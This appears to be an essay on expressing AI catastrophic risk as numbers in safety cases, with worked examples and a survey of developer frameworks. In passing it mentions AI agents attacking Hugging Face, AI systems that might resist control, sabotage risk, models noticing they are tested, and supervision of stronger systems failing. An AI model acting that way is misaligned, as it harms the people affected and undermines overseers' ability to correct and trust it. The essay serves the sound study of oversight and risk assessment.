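Those probabilities are credences in the claims, and a claim may contain a probability of its own. An assessor might be 95% confident that the chance of a serious attack is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The 95% measures the assessor's confidence in the argument for that limit. A developer can often raise this confidence by making a weaker claim about the risk, such as that it is below 1 in 1,000 per year.

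### How doubts add up

The seven-day claim depends on seven smaller judgements, all of which must be right. Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities of these judgements in two ways. The first was to multiply them, which assumes that the judgements are independent. The second was to add up the chances that each judgement is wrong, which gives a minimum probability that all seven are right. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any is wrong is at most 7%, so the chance that all are right is at least 93%. The second method does not assume independence, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that it does.

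Their illustration used modest figures, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main pieces of evidence. Multiplying the seven confidence levels gave about 20% overall, and adding up the doubts gave a guaranteed minimum of zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3%. They doubt that developers could achieve this, and these judgements are only a small part of the full safety case.

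The requirement is less strict if the doubts overlap. If all seven judgements could be wrong only because of the same shared mistake, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence overall. A shared cause of failure is dangerous for backup systems, where only one has to work, but it helps here because all seven judgements have to be right. A second, independent argument for the same claim would also raise confidence, as Ord and colleagues recommend.

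This arithmetic does not show where the starting probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. Anyone can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over asking people. The answers could still be wrong, especially if the models share the same mistakes. For the new kinds of attack, nobody can say how likely monitoring is to miss an attack that nobody has imagined.

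### A proof, a test and a judgement combined

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the failure that worries it is money going to the wrong recipient. Its evidence has three parts:

- Engineers have proved that a small program blocks every payment to an account that is not on the company's list of suppliers. They allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof does not apply to the running system, in which case they expect 1 payment in 100 to leave the list.
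- The agent chose the right supplier for all 3,000 invoices in a random sample from last year.
- The company's assessors think there is a 5% chance that this year's invoices differ in a way that matters. If so, they expect the agent to get 2% of payments wrong.

The test gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate at 95% confidence. The company cannot simply add this bound to the other figures, because a confidence level is not a credence, or degree of belief. An assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible would now estimate a 1 in 3,002 chance that the next payment is wrong under the tested conditions. The company can calculate the overall chance of a wrong payment by multiplying each error rate by the probability that it applies and adding the results.

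| Source of the failure | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The proof does not apply | 0.001% | 1% |
| The agent errs under tested conditions | 0.032% | 24% |
| Conditions differ from the test | 0.100% | 75% |
| Total | 0.133% | 100% |

The assessors' judgement about conditions contributes more to the total than the test result does. A perfect proof would lower the total by less than 1%, and 27,000 more clean tests on last year's invoices would lower it by about a fifth. The test result would matter more only if the assessors put the chance of different conditions below about 1.6%.

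It would be far more useful to let the agent prepare 300 of this year's payments while staff check each one. If conditions had changed as the assessors feared, the agent would have only a 0.2% chance of getting all 300 right. After a clean result, their 5% doubt should fall to roughly 0.01%, and the total to about 0.03%. This test can detect only changes that have already happened, so it would not show what happens once fraudsters learn how the agent reads invoices.

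### What AI developers publish

In 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating. Neither organisation expressed "very low" as a probability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a number for the severity of harm but not for its likelihood. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with a dangerous level of capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses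 Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also began to apply safety cases to training. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

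The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model. One recommendation is to track how often models recognise that they are in a test and to set levels at which training must stop. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the approval procedure. A member of another team writes a dissenting report with a separate risk assessment, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, plans to pause all affected runs take effect immediately.

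In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and that every model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. The veto and the dissenting report make it harder for one team to approve its own work, but each reviewer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

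The law does not require developers to be more precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. Developers that sign the EU code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and to compare the estimates with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. But they may express an estimate as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without giving a numerical probability.

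Some companies publish numerical limits on test scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out the policies of the developers xAI and Magic for relying heavily on benchmarks. In 2025, for example, xAI set a limit of under 50% dishonest answers on a test called MASK. Anyone can check such a score, but it does not show how likely the model is to cause harm.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the whole industry to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help regulators tell when a model has reached a threshold, but somebody would still have to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has also asked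 for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### What present methods can support

Developers could not adopt aviation's numbers for AI systems. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes quantitative bounds on risk as a possible route to the kind of assurance that jet engines and nuclear reactors have. But it concludes that present models and methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. The 2026 verification contest, whose transformers had about 70,000 parameters, gives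 no reason to revise its conclusion about assurance.

*Science of Safe AI* notes that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to integrate into larger systems, particularly those that combine AI with traditional software. Suppose engineers prove that a car will stop in time whenever its camera system reports a pedestrian, and tests show that the camera system misses a pedestrian in at most 1 video frame in 1,000. The proof does not apply when the camera system misses someone. Even if the system has ten frames in which to detect each pedestrian, the engineers cannot multiply the ten error rates to get the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten, because the system may miss somebody in dark clothing every time. Unless they know how the errors are related, they can claim only that this probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

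They could avoid the problem by assuming the worst about every frame, but the workshop's participants worried that this could make a system overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

### Whether developers should publish numbers

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly advanced system, rather than rely on feeling good about it. His own estimate was about 90%. He compared the calculation he wanted with those physicists made before the first nuclear test to check that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of those physicists, later recalled that they would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million.

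His figure draws on his research with Joshua Engels and others on using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They measured how often this worked in simple games, such as a debate in which one side argues for a false answer. When the stronger system had an advantage equivalent to winning about ten in eleven games of chess, supervision succeeded less than 52% of the time. The *Singapore Consensus*, which Tegmark helped to write, recommends more work of this kind to estimate how well each strategy for controlling AI would perform. But using results from games to estimate the success rate in a company that uses several safeguards at once takes the kind of judgement that dominated the payment example.

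The comparison with the nuclear test also has a weakness. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, wrote in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible. Physicists could calculate how quickly burning air would lose energy and show that the fire would go out. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI system that might resist control.

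Other supporters of numerical risk estimates would build them as nuclear analysts do. Wisakanto and colleagues set out a method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Guided by a workbook, assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the steps by which each could lead to harm, estimate the risk along each path, and record their reasons and uncertainty.

Critics object that the results would be falsely precise. Suppose assessors expect 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, and think that 1 in 100 will get past its safeguards and 1 in 1,000 of those will cause a disaster. Multiplying these figures gives a 1% chance of disaster per year. But if each figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, with independent errors, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54 either way. The true rate could then be anywhere from one disaster in 5,400 years to one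 every two years. A published figure of 1% would look like a measurement, and a company could adjust any of the three guesses until the result was acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that absolute probabilities for whole safety cases are often reliable. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to establish numerical confidence in a safety case, but thought that trying to do so could improve the case by showing which doubts matter most. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk is acceptable and use that to decide which capabilities need which safeguards. Until risk estimates improve, companies would base actual decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities.

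Defenders of numerical probabilities usually answer the charge of false precision by arguing that a verbal rating contains the same judgement but hides it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The phrase "very low" can conceal a much larger disagreement. Many people would use it for an annual probability of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, but for a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, the first means an average of ten deaths a year and the second means an average of one death a century.

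A company's official wording may also leave out disagreements among its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes one of the three, Mikita Balesni, who wrote while at OpenAI that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. This is his personal estimate about AI in general, not a calculated risk for any OpenAI model, but a reader could not guess from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" that a safety researcher there held it.

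The objection about false precision is strongest against a single figure and much weaker against a range published with its assumptions. In the misuse example, "between 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 2 per year" shows how little the assessors know, which "low" does not. A reader who disagrees with the estimate of 1,000 attempts can replace it and recalculate.

Outsiders would still need to check the figures. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', except for details such as model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

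Nobody can check a one-in-a-million estimate for a catastrophe against experience, but many of the events that could lead to one are common enough to count. A developer could publish a forecast of how many training runs will trigger a serious alert in the next three months, or how often staff will miss the deadline for responding to one. If the forecasts are repeatedly too low, outsiders have a reason to distrust the developer's estimates for rarer events too.
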